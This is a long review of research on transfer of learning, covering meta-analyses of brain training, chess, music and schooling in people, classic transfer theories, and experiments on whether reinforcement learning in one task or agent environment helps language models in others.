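The exact zero in the last cell is somewhat suspect. When the main correction found no convincing sign of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. They also set aside strongly negative estimates, assuming that training cannot truly make people worse at other things. These choices pull the corrected figures towards zero from both sides, and because of that assumption, the analysis provides little evidence about negative transfer.

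The uncorrected results do not depend on these choices, and they are hardly more encouraging. When Sala and colleagues directly pooled all 134 samples with active controls, the average far-transfer effect was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). The top of that range is about one point on an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points. The data are compatible with a benefit of that size, but they rule out an average benefit large enough for most people to notice.

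Sala and colleagues go further, calling the lack of generalization an "invariant of human cognition". Their evidence comes from tests taken immediately after programmes that mostly lasted weeks or months, and they acknowledge that it applies only to the programmes and populations they examined. Some of those had very few samples with active controls, for example three for chess and four for video games in older adults. Sala and Gobet's earlier meta-analyses supplied seven of the ten groups of studies in the third model, so the result depends more on one research team than the size of the analysis suggests.

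### Similarity to the trained task

Near and far transfer lie on a gradient, which is clearest in research on Cogmed, a commercial working-memory programme. Users recall sequences of items on a screen, and the sequences get longer as users improve. The programme takes five weeks, in sessions of up to 45 minutes. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies with 637 effect sizes and 3,059 participants. It separated memory tests that closely resemble the Cogmed exercises from those that do not.

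| Type of test | Effect right after training | Effect at a later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tests resembling the exercises | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Other memory tests | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Attention, intelligence, language and mathematics | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Correcting for publication bias lowers the first figure to about 0.45 and barely changes the second. The far-transfer effect is not statistically different from zero at either time, which counts against the idea that general benefits take months to appear. The effect also did not depend on participants' age or on whether they had a clinical condition, although Cogmed's promoters had expected people with poor working memory to benefit most.

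In a 2020 meta-analysis of working-memory training in typically developing children, Sala and Gobet also found that gains on memory tests were larger the more the test resembled the trained task. Far transfer was again close to zero in studies with active controls. The meta-analysis covered 41 studies, 393 effect sizes and 2,375 participants.

People who improve on a memory test after such training may have gained memory capacity, or they may only have become better at that type of test. Sala and colleagues favour the second explanation. Greater capacity should also have improved reasoning and schoolwork, which both draw on working memory, but the training improved neither. The gains were also mainly on memory tests that resembled the exercises, whereas greater capacity should have helped with all memory tests.

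### Chess and music

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Stronger players also score higher than weaker ones. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess and to do well at it, so only experiments can show whether learning chess makes anyone cleverer.

Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis found that chess lessons raised children's cognitive and academic scores by 0.34 standard deviations on average, and their mathematics scores by 0.38. But only one of the studies had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. In 2019, Sala and colleagues dropped 18 of the 24 studies, mostly because these had used questionnaires, had no test before the lessons or had let participants choose their own group. They added three other studies, and the average was then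 0.13 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.27). The three samples with active controls averaged 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25). On this evidence, chess lessons might do nothing for mathematics or might help a fair amount. The argument that they don't help relies more on the similarity between chess and other programmes than on experiments with chess itself.

Music training has been studied more. In the 2017 meta-analysis, music lessons had an average effect of 0.25 compared with passive control groups and 0.03 compared with active ones. Sala and Gobet's larger 2020 analysis of 54 studies and 6,984 children again concluded that music lessons do not improve other cognitive or academic skills, according to Neuroscience News' *Music Training May Not Make Children Smarter After All*.

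In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed those data using Sala and Gobet's own file and program, and disagreed with them. They could not confirm that studies with random assignment gave different results from studies without it. They also found that Sala and Gobet had excluded near-transfer effects for the music groups but not for the active control groups.

Suppose, for example, that one class takes music lessons while another practises picking out the sounds in words, and both then take a test of language skills. The test measures far transfer for the music class and near transfer for the other. If both classes improve equally, the measured effect of music is zero, even though the music lessons improved language skills as much as direct practice did. Bigand and Tillmann report evidence that music can compete with language training in this way. Their reanalysis found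 a statistically significant effect of 0.234, and they suggest that music may be special in allowing small far-transfer effects.

The objection is a good one, and Sala and Gobet had already accepted its logic in their Cogmed analysis with Aksayli, which excluded results where the control group had practised something close to the test, such as a mathematics course before a mathematics test. An active control group can hide a real benefit as well as expose a false one. But the reanalysis uses the same studies, so it is subject to any publication bias in them. Later meta-analyses of music training have continued to disagree, and several have found gains. Music is therefore the best candidate for an exception among the programmes covered here. Even if Bigand and Tillmann's figure is right, the effect of music training is about as large as Cogmed's effect on memory tests that differ from its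 exercises.

### Whether averages hide programmes that work

Many researchers in the field reject pooling results from different programmes. In 2019, Green and 47 colleagues argued that each programme differs and will produce its own pattern of effects, so a label as broad as "brain training" is of little use. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive Training* that this claim can be tested. If some programmes worked and others did not, results would vary more than chance would explain, and for far transfer they hardly do. This reply is strong for working-memory training, where 70 samples have active controls, but weak for chess, where three samples could easily fail to reveal a real difference.

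Researchers also disagree about whether the type of control group matters. Au and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the choice between active and passive controls makes no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that Au's team pooled meta-analyses that shared some studies, mixed near with far transfer, and counted undemanding activities as active controls. Their own results vary. For far transfer from working-memory training, they put the placebo effect at 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations at most, but they found none for video games, and the type of control group made no significant difference in the Cogmed analysis. If Au and colleagues are right, the better estimate of far transfer before any correction for publication bias is 0.12 instead of 0.04, which would be a real but small effect.

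A programme could also help some people and not others. Meta-analyses of averages can't rule out a small minority who benefit, although they give no reason to think one exists. Gobet and Sala argue that if training helped some people and left the rest unchanged, the average effect would be above zero. An average of exactly zero would then mean that the training harmed somebody, which they find absurd. But no experiment can establish that the average is exactly zero. If one participant in ten gained half a standard deviation and the others gained nothing, the average would be 0.05, which lies inside the confidence interval for the 134 samples with active controls.

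### Two large trials reported in 2026

The typical experiment in these meta-analyses was small, so large trials are a useful check. *A digital intervention to protect cognitive health in older adults* (Little, Essery and colleagues, August 2026) reported first results from 11,563 British people aged 60 to 85 with low scores on a reasoning test. One group received a single page of advice on keeping the mind healthy. Another had access to a website, Active Brains, which encouraged exercise and a Mediterranean diet and offered up to 12 brain-training games. A third had the website and brief support by phone or email.

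After a year, the people with only the advice sheet had improved by 0.44 standard deviations on the reasoning test. Without a control group, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the website. Compared with the advice-sheet group, people given the website improved by 0.06 more, and people given the website with support improved by 0.11 more. Both differences are statistically significant, so a large enough trial can detect effects of the size at issue in the meta-analyses. Neither version of the programme significantly improved digit span, learning pairs of items or managing everyday tasks, though the supported group did slightly better on a test of spatial memory.

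These small gains in reasoning are weak evidence of transfer from the games. The programme combined the games with diet and exercise, participants knew which group they were in, and the control group was a passive one that received an advice sheet. About a third of the website group also had no reasoning score at the end, compared with a fifth of the control group. However, the results barely changed when the researchers analysed only those who finished.

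The more famous result comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that received no training. Training lasted up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed exercise. Participants identified an object that appeared ever more briefly in the centre of a screen, then did so while also spotting a target towards the edge.

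ACTIVE provides good evidence that near transfer can last. Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved in the ability they had practised, and the speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage ten years later. The evidence for broader transfer was less clear. Trained participants reported less difficulty with everyday activities after ten years, but Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) acknowledged in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that such training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

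*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, February 2026) followed 2,021 of the participants through their medical insurance records until 2019. Doctors had diagnosed dementia in 48.7% of the control group and in 44% to 45% of each of the three training groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Some participants who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions also received booster sessions about one and three years after the original training. The result that made the news was that among people who had speed training and were due to receive boosters, the rate of diagnosis was 25% lower than in the control group (confidence interval 5% to 41% lower). Speed training without boosters made no difference.

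Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, criticised this comparison in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. The booster group included only people well enough to finish most of the original training, while the control group included everybody. The researchers also compared six such subgroups with the control group without correcting for the number of comparisons. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, but the simplest correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0083.

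Coe and colleagues avoided the first of these problems in one comparison by assigning the boosters at random among people who had finished the original training, so those with and without boosters should have been alike at the start. Within the speed group, those assigned to boosters had a 19% lower rate of dementia diagnosis, with an interval from 34% lower to no difference. The result is borderline but worth a new trial. Even if one confirmed it, the result would not overturn the meta-analyses, because being diagnosed with dementia later is not evidence of better general reasoning or memory.

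Supporters of speed training also point to effects on daily life. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* lists a 48% reduction in at-fault car crashes among trained people. The exercise trains people to watch what is straight ahead while noticing something at the edge of view. Drivers have to do the same, so the reduction is weaker evidence of far transfer than it would be if driving were unrelated to the exercise.

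## When human learning does carry over

Speed training and driving have elements in common, and psychologists have explained transfer by such overlap for more than a century. Before that, many educators believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that studying Latin and mathematics strengthens the whole mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this doctrine in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) by giving people a lot of practice at one narrow skill and measuring similar skills before and after.

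In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. They were tested before and after on marking words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words and capital As. Eight more people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. The practice helped much less with other words than with the trained ones. Among the untrained tasks, accuracy rose most for words containing s and p, or e and r, pairs that each include a practised letter. Another participant practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time needed by 30% and halved the errors. On other parts of speech, this person was hardly any faster after the practice and made 50 errors instead of 15. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and several had only one participant, but the pattern recurred across them.

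They concluded that practice at one activity improves another only where the two share "identical elements". In Thorndike's example, learning to add helps with multiplication because adding is part of multiplying.

In 1908 Charles Judd reported a result that seems to go beyond this rule. Boys practised hitting a target under water, which is hard because light bends at the surface and makes the target appear out of place. Judd had taught one group about refraction. With the target 12 inches down, both groups were equally slow to learn, so the theory was no substitute for practice. When Judd raised the target to 4 inches, the boys had to adjust their aim differently but the same principle applied, and those who knew it soon overtook the others.

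Thorndike could have replied that the principle was itself the shared element, since his list of elements included general principles and ideas of method. That reply keeps the rule consistent with the result but makes the rule hard to test. As the National Academies chapter *Transfer* points out, the explanation is circular if researchers look for what two tasks have in common only after transfer has occurred. For a theory to be useful, researchers have to be able to use it to identify the shared elements beforehand.

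### From one text editor to another

In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed that the elements are production rules. A production rule links a condition to an action, for example "if the task is to delete this line, press control-K". They wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in three programs, and used the proportion of rules that two programs shared to predict how much practice with one would help with the other.

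*The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) describes the experiment they used to test this. The participants were students at a secretarial school who typed well but had never used a text editor. For three hours a day over six days, they used text editors to make corrections marked on printed pages. Of the three editors in the experiment, ED and EDT were line editors, which showed one line at a time and changed it through typed commands. Emacs showed a page of text with a cursor, as word processors do now. Some students used Emacs throughout, and others began with one or both of the line editors.

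The measure of transfer compares students who switch to an editor with two other groups, beginners and people who have used that editor from the start:

transfer = (beginners' time − switchers' time) ÷ (beginners' time − continuing users' time)

Beginners needed 115 seconds per correction in ED. Students who had spent two days on EDT needed 46 seconds on their first day with ED, and students who had used ED from the start needed 44 seconds on the same day. Practice on EDT therefore saved 69 seconds per correction, compared with 71 for the same amount of practice on ED, a transfer of 97%.

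Unlike the transfer ratio used for models, this measure compares the gain with what practice on the new task itself would have achieved.

Most of the learning took place in the pauses where students planned what to do, so Singley and Anderson analysed those separately. The last column below gives the results of a later model by Taatgen.

| Stage of the correction | Switch | Transfer in students | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
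|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to reach the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Planning how to change the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Singley and Anderson's count of shared rules correctly predicted that learning one line editor would help students more with another line editor than with Emacs. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports that a similar model successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in whether the user named the action or the object first. But Singley and Anderson's count predicted only about half of the transfer from line editors to Emacs, so the students had also learned something useful that did not consist of whole rules.

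### Smaller steps

Taatgen thinks production rules are too large to be the elements. The rule about control-K combines a fact about Emacs with a sequence of steps that any editor requires. The person checks that the printed page marks a deletion, checks that it is time to choose an edit, sends a keystroke and moves to the next stage. Only the keystroke differs between editors. It is control-K in Emacs, "d" in EDT and ".d" in ED.

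In Taatgen's theory, the smallest steps either compare two pieces of information or copy one from one part of the mind to another, such as from sight to memory. The model has 1,692 of these steps, and none refers to a particular subject. A beginner carries out a task one step at a time, following instructions held in memory. With practice, steps that often follow one another combine into longer sequences, and eventually a whole sequence combines with the specific facts of the task to form a fast rule that works only for that task. The sequences formed along the way remain available for other tasks. Someone who has learned to delete lines in ED already has the sequence needed in Emacs and only has to add the new keystroke.

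Two tasks can share such sequences even if their subjects are unrelated. To count from 2 to 5, a person recalls the number after 2, checks whether it is 5, and repeats. To decide whether a canary is an animal, the person can recall that a canary is a bird, check whether that answers the question, and repeat. In Taatgen's simulation, learning to count speeds up learning to answer questions like the one about the canary.

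The theory also implies that long practice at one task can reduce transfer. As practice continues, less of it goes into forming general sequences and more into rules for that task alone. When Taatgen trained the simulation on ED for longer before switching it to another editor, the percentage of transfer fell. There is only a little evidence of the same decline in people.

The better fit to the text-editor data is less impressive than it looks, because Taatgen knew the results when building the model and set its learning speed differently for different experiments. Taatgen acknowledges that the theory had explained existing results but had not yet predicted new ones. The theory also offers an explanation for experiments in which working-memory training improved performance on tests unlike the training tasks, which is that people learn to prepare for what is coming. Such benefits nearly vanish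 when studies with active control groups are pooled, so the theory may explain an effect that rarely occurs.

Practice can also produce large gains without building a transferable procedure. *Transfer* describes an experiment by Logan and Klapp in which people counted forward through the alphabet to judge whether sums such as "A + 2 = D" were correct. At first, each extra letter to count added 486 milliseconds to their response time. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 sums each, it added only 45. When the researchers changed the letters, the delay returned almost to its original length. People had stopped counting and were remembering the answers, which they could do only because the same sums kept coming back.

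### Noticing that old knowledge applies

Someone may know everything that a new problem requires and still not use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and later experiments. Students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send a large force down any one road because it would set off mines. He divides the army into small groups, which approach by different roads and arrive together. The students then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with radiation when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

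In the figures usually quoted from these experiments, about 10% of students find this solution without reading the story, about 30% after reading it, and about 75% after reading it and getting a hint to use it. The hint reveals nothing about rays or tumours, so the students who needed it already had the idea and could adapt it, but hadn't realised the story was relevant. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak found that students were more likely to make the connection unaided after comparing two stories with the same solution, which helped them separate the general solution from details such as armies and roads.

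The tumour experiments show that a test can underestimate what people have learned, and that a test which names the relevant skill can overestimate what they will do at work. They do not show that anyone became better at reasoning in general. Ordinary training often makes the relevant skill obvious too. Charney and Reder observed, in research on learning to use computers, that if every exercise makes it obvious which procedure to use, nobody practises recognising when to use it.

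Learning can also carry over without a deliberate comparison. In a 2011 experiment by Day and Goldstone, people who had learned to control a ball swinging between two elastic bands were better at stabilising a city's population. According to Day and Goldstone, participants reused parts of their mental model of the ball without consciously drawing an analogy.

### Learning to program

Computer programming has the largest body of evidence that learning one skill brings broad benefits. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 539 effect sizes from 105 studies. Learning to program improved performance on tests close to programming by 0.75 standard deviations and on other tests by 0.47. The gains were largest in creative thinking, mathematics and monitoring one's own thinking, and smallest in literacy and school achievement.

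An effect of 0.47 on tests unlike the training is far larger than working-memory training produced, but much of it may come from how the studies were designed. Some comparison groups received other teaching while others received nothing extra, and effects were significantly larger in studies where the comparison group received nothing extra. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Chess lessons seemed nearly as effective until researchers excluded the weaker studies.

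The part of the benefit that is real probably comes from shared content. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, from the American Federation of Teachers, attributes it to concepts that programming shares with the skills that improved. Literacy did not improve, though a rise in general ability should have helped with reading too. Programmers and people solving mathematical problems both use variables, break problems into parts and look for their own mistakes. Transfer can be narrow even within programming. In two studies that *Transfer* cites, people who practised working out what expressions in the language LISP would do got better at this for new expressions, but not at writing their own, and practice at writing expressions did not help with working them out.

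### A year of school

The evidence that schooling raises scores on tests of general ability is stronger. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled 142 effect sizes from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. An extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, or 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations.

Nobody assigns children to different amounts of school at random, so the studies used three other designs. Some compared people who had similar scores when young but later got different amounts of education. These estimated a gain of about 1 point per year of education, although the people who stayed on may also have differed in ways that the early test missed. Others used laws that raised the school-leaving age, comparing people young enough to be affected with those just too old, and found a gain of about 2 points. The rest compared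 children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, and found a gain of about 5. All three designs found a positive effect, which is persuasive because they have different weaknesses. The benefits also appeared in every broad category of ability and lasted into old age.

Higher scores could still come from many particular skills rather than one general improvement. Intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly, and students also practise sitting still and answering questions. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this in Scottish people tested at 11 and again at about 70. The results were most consistent with education directly raising scores on particular tests, rather than raising the general factor that all the tests share.

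The subjects pupils take may matter less than one would expect. In the 1920s Thorndike tested thousands of American high-school pupils at the start and end of a year, and found only small differences in intellectual gain between those who took Latin, mathematics, science or cookery. The pupils with the highest initial scores gained the most whatever they studied. School may therefore succeed where computer exercises fail because it teaches many things over hundreds of hours, so any later test is likely to draw on some of them. The broad improvement would then come from many short-range gains rather than from far transfer.

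### Measuring how fast people learn the next task

Except for the text-editor test, these tests mainly measure what people can do straight away. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999) that this is the wrong standard for most education. They called the usual method "sequestered problem solving" because it keeps people away from books, colleagues and second attempts, all of which a new employee normally has. They proposed measuring preparation for future learning instead, by giving people a chance to learn the new task and seeing how much they gain from it.

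In one of their examples, ten-year-olds and college students planned how to protect bald eagles. Both groups produced poor plans, with no sign that the students' extra years of education had helped. But when they listed what they would need to find out, the children asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the students asked about the ecosystems that eagles depend on. The students' questions suggest that they were better prepared to learn, but this evidence is indirect, and the groups differed in much more than schooling.

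Bransford and Schwartz had better evidence from an experiment on teaching psychology. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic memory studies, while others summarised a chapter about the same studies. Both groups then heard the same lecture. The students who had analysed data did much better on a later test in which they predicted the results of a new study. Another group that analysed the data twice but heard no lecture did poorly. A test before the lecture would therefore have missed most of the value of analysing the data, which was that it helped students learn from the lecture.

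Thorndike and Woodworth had already noted in 1901 that training might leave someone no better at a second task but quicker to learn it, and that their experiments measured ability and not the ability to improve. The text-editor experiment captures some of this effect, because each day's score averages three hours of work during which the students were still learning the new program. The meta-analyses of cognitive training mostly do not capture it, since their tests leave little time to learn. They could have missed such a benefit, but demonstrating one would take an active control group that gets the same opportunity to learn the new task.

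## Training in one environment and testing in another

Like most studies of cognitive training, most experiments on language models test what the learner can do straight away. In the simplest experiments, the model answers questions in a single turn, without acting in an environment.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with their versions from before RL, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the subjects used in training and lowered it by 3.2 points in the others. The effect varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in the subject it was trained on and lost 23 elsewhere, while another gained about 25 in both.

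The developers of these models had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained separate copies of one small reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. No copy improved significantly overall on tests outside its own subject. Training in mathematics did help with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with the knowledge-heavy subjects. When they repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas in the original model it had fallen by 1.8. They describe the two results as consistent because the gap between the gains inside and outside mathematics was about five points in both, but the change from a loss to a gain matters more to anyone who wants to use the model outside mathematics.

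Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a more favourable result with a larger model that had not been fine-tuned or trained with RL. RL on mathematics raised its average on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8, and its average on four other reasoning tests from 30.2 to 51.0. (The paper gives the last average as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.) The transfer ratio is 0.80, which is very high. However, about two thirds of the gain outside mathematics came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and without that test the ratio is 0.37. Training the model to imitate another model's mathematical solutions raised the planning score just as much, so the starting model may have been failing for some simple reason, such as not giving its answers in the expected form.

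Imitation lowered the average score on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while RL raised it. The average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 or 29.0 after imitation, depending on the style of the solutions, and rose to 53.2 after RL. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 20 existing models.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

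A new environment changes the form of an agent's actions and of the results it gets back, as well as the subject matter. Xi and colleagues studied this with two Qwen2.5 models (three and seven billion parameters) in five text environments. Four appeared earlier: WebShop (a shop), SearchQA (a search engine), ALFWorld (a household) and BabyAI (a grid world). The fifth, TextCraft, is a game about crafting items from ingredients.

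They first tested transfer within a single environment. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard halves by how often the larger model succeeded before training, then trained on each half separately. The table gives the larger model's scores on the hard tasks. The last column uses the measure from the text-editor experiment, the gain from training on easy tasks divided by the gain from training on hard ones.

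| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

In three of the environments, the model learned nearly everything it needed for the hard tasks from the easy ones. Secretarial students transferred about as much from one line editor to another. Much of what a model learns in an environment seems to be how the environment works, such as which commands it accepts and where to find information, which is the same for every task there. Models also learned to waste fewer steps. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks cut the smaller model's average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2.

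### From one environment to four others

Xi and colleagues then trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. Each cell below gives the change in points for the smaller model, then the larger one.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting score) | 15.3 / 28.6 | 23.7 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.2 / 26.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
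| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

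The held-in gains, on the diagonal, average 50.7 points for the smaller model and 41.5 for the larger one. The held-out gains average 3.3 and 3.4 points. The transfer ratios are therefore

smaller model: 3.3 ÷ 50.7 = 0.07

larger model: 3.4 ÷ 41.5 = 0.08

For every ten points a model gained in its training environment, it gained less than one point in the others. Training in one environment usually raised scores in the others, with gains in 28 of the 40 held-out cells, but many of the changes are small enough to be chance because each environment had only 90 to 400 test tasks.

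The averages also depend heavily on which environments are used for testing. More than 60% of the larger model's net held-out gain came from BabyAI. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, training in other environments made no difference on average or slightly hurt performance, for both models. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easier to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. ALFWorld is strict about the wording of commands and answers every invalid one with "Nothing happens", so an agent with the wrong habits gets no help in correcting them.

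The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the larger model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. This 18.5-point gain was larger than the model's gain in SearchQA itself, but only about a third of what direct training in WebShop achieved. Xi and colleagues compared sessions from before and after training. The starting model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar, which brought up irrelevant products, and it struggled to pick out the important details from long pages. The trained model searched for key details and found the right product. Thorndike would have called searching an identical element. Training in WebShop added only 2.1 points in SearchQA. Searching may have been what the model lacked in WebShop, while in SearchQA it also had to know or work out the answer.

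The largest drop came when the larger model was trained on BabyAI and tested on WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list and could no longer choose valid actions without it. They base this on reading the model's sessions. One reason to doubt it is that, in their own results, the smaller model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points. A convincing test would be to remove the list during training and check whether the drop disappears.

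### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment until it stopped improving and then continued training it in another, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The model kept most of what it had learned in the first environment, where its score fell by an average of 2 points during the second round of training. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

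They also write that the model generally matched or exceeded the score of a model trained only in the second environment, but its final score was lower in 15 of the 20 runs and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. Earlier training therefore gave the model no lasting advantage. The model may still have learned faster at first, which is closer to what Bransford and Schwartz wanted to measure in people, but the final scores can't show whether it did.

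Training in a second environment did little to improve the model's scores in the three environments it had not trained in. On average, they were 3.8 points above the starting model's after two rounds of training, compared with 3.4 after one. The order of training could matter more than the number of environments. The model scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that it helps to start with the environment that gives more feedback.

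These runs also suggest that the BabyAI failure depends partly on what the model trained in first. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the model's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Adding it after SearchQA lowered the score only from 47.1 to 44.4, and adding it after WebShop itself caused practically no loss. How much training harms a skill can depend on how well the model has already learned that skill.

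### A study in which other skills got worse

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found losses nearly everywhere. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the Sokoban box-pushing puzzle and the SciWorld laboratory. They repeated each 150-step run with three random seeds.

The original Llama model needed preliminary training, so the experiment has two starting models. The shop-primed model had only the short run of RL in WebShop. The fine-tuned model was instead trained to imitate a mix of the SciWorld demonstrations and the Llama model's own sessions in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent. It omits the shop-primed model in SciWorld because its success rate there stayed near zero.

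| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-primed | (Before training) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | |
| | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | |
| Fine-tuned | (Before training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
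| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Both models gained about 36 points on average in their training environments. In the other environments, the shop-primed model lost an average of 9.5 points and the fine-tuned model lost 4.4, so the transfer ratios are −0.27 and −0.12. The fine-tuned model got worse in all 12 held-out tests. The shop-primed model improved slightly in two of its six, both in Sokoban.

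### What reduced the losses

Some training environments did less harm than others. The fine-tuned model lost an average of 2.2 points elsewhere after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the environments that might explain this order and settled on two:

- State richness is the amount of information the agent has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. Sokoban, WebShop and SciWorld average around 3,000 characters, and ALFWorld about 1,600.
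- Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long plan. They estimate it from the number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50. Sokoban and SciWorld average about 44 steps, ALFWorld 42 and WebShop 34.

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both planning and richness, while WebShop scores low on planning and ALFWorld scores low on richness. Many other pairs of properties would fit a ranking of only four environments, and Liu and colleagues themselves call this evidence indicative. The planning measure is especially weak because it separates ALFWorld from Sokoban by only two steps and partly reflects how often this particular model fails.

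A simpler explanation is that a model loses more elsewhere when training changes it more. ALFWorld produced the largest held-in gain and the largest losses, and SciWorld the smallest of both. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training for longer in Sokoban and SciWorld. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the model's held-in gain exceeded ALFWorld's, but its average loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for ALFWorld, so the choice of environment matters. The amount of training matters too, since training for longer in SciWorld raised the average loss from 2.2 points to 4.0. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in single-turn mathematics, where the gap between gains inside and outside the subject widened as training went on.

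There is better evidence for state richness, because Liu and colleagues could change it without changing the task. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read. An agent in ALFWorld might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a page from a shop. The text lowered the models' scores almost not at all in the environment where they trained, and it raised their scores elsewhere by an average of 3.6 points for the shop-primed model and 2.3 for the fine-tuned one. These gains made up for around 40% of the losses. (The figures are in points because the percentage improvements published for the shop-primed model do not follow from the success rates in the same table.) In the best case, the text raised the ALFWorld score of the fine-tuned model trained in WebShop from 17.0 to 25.8, which was above its score before the training.

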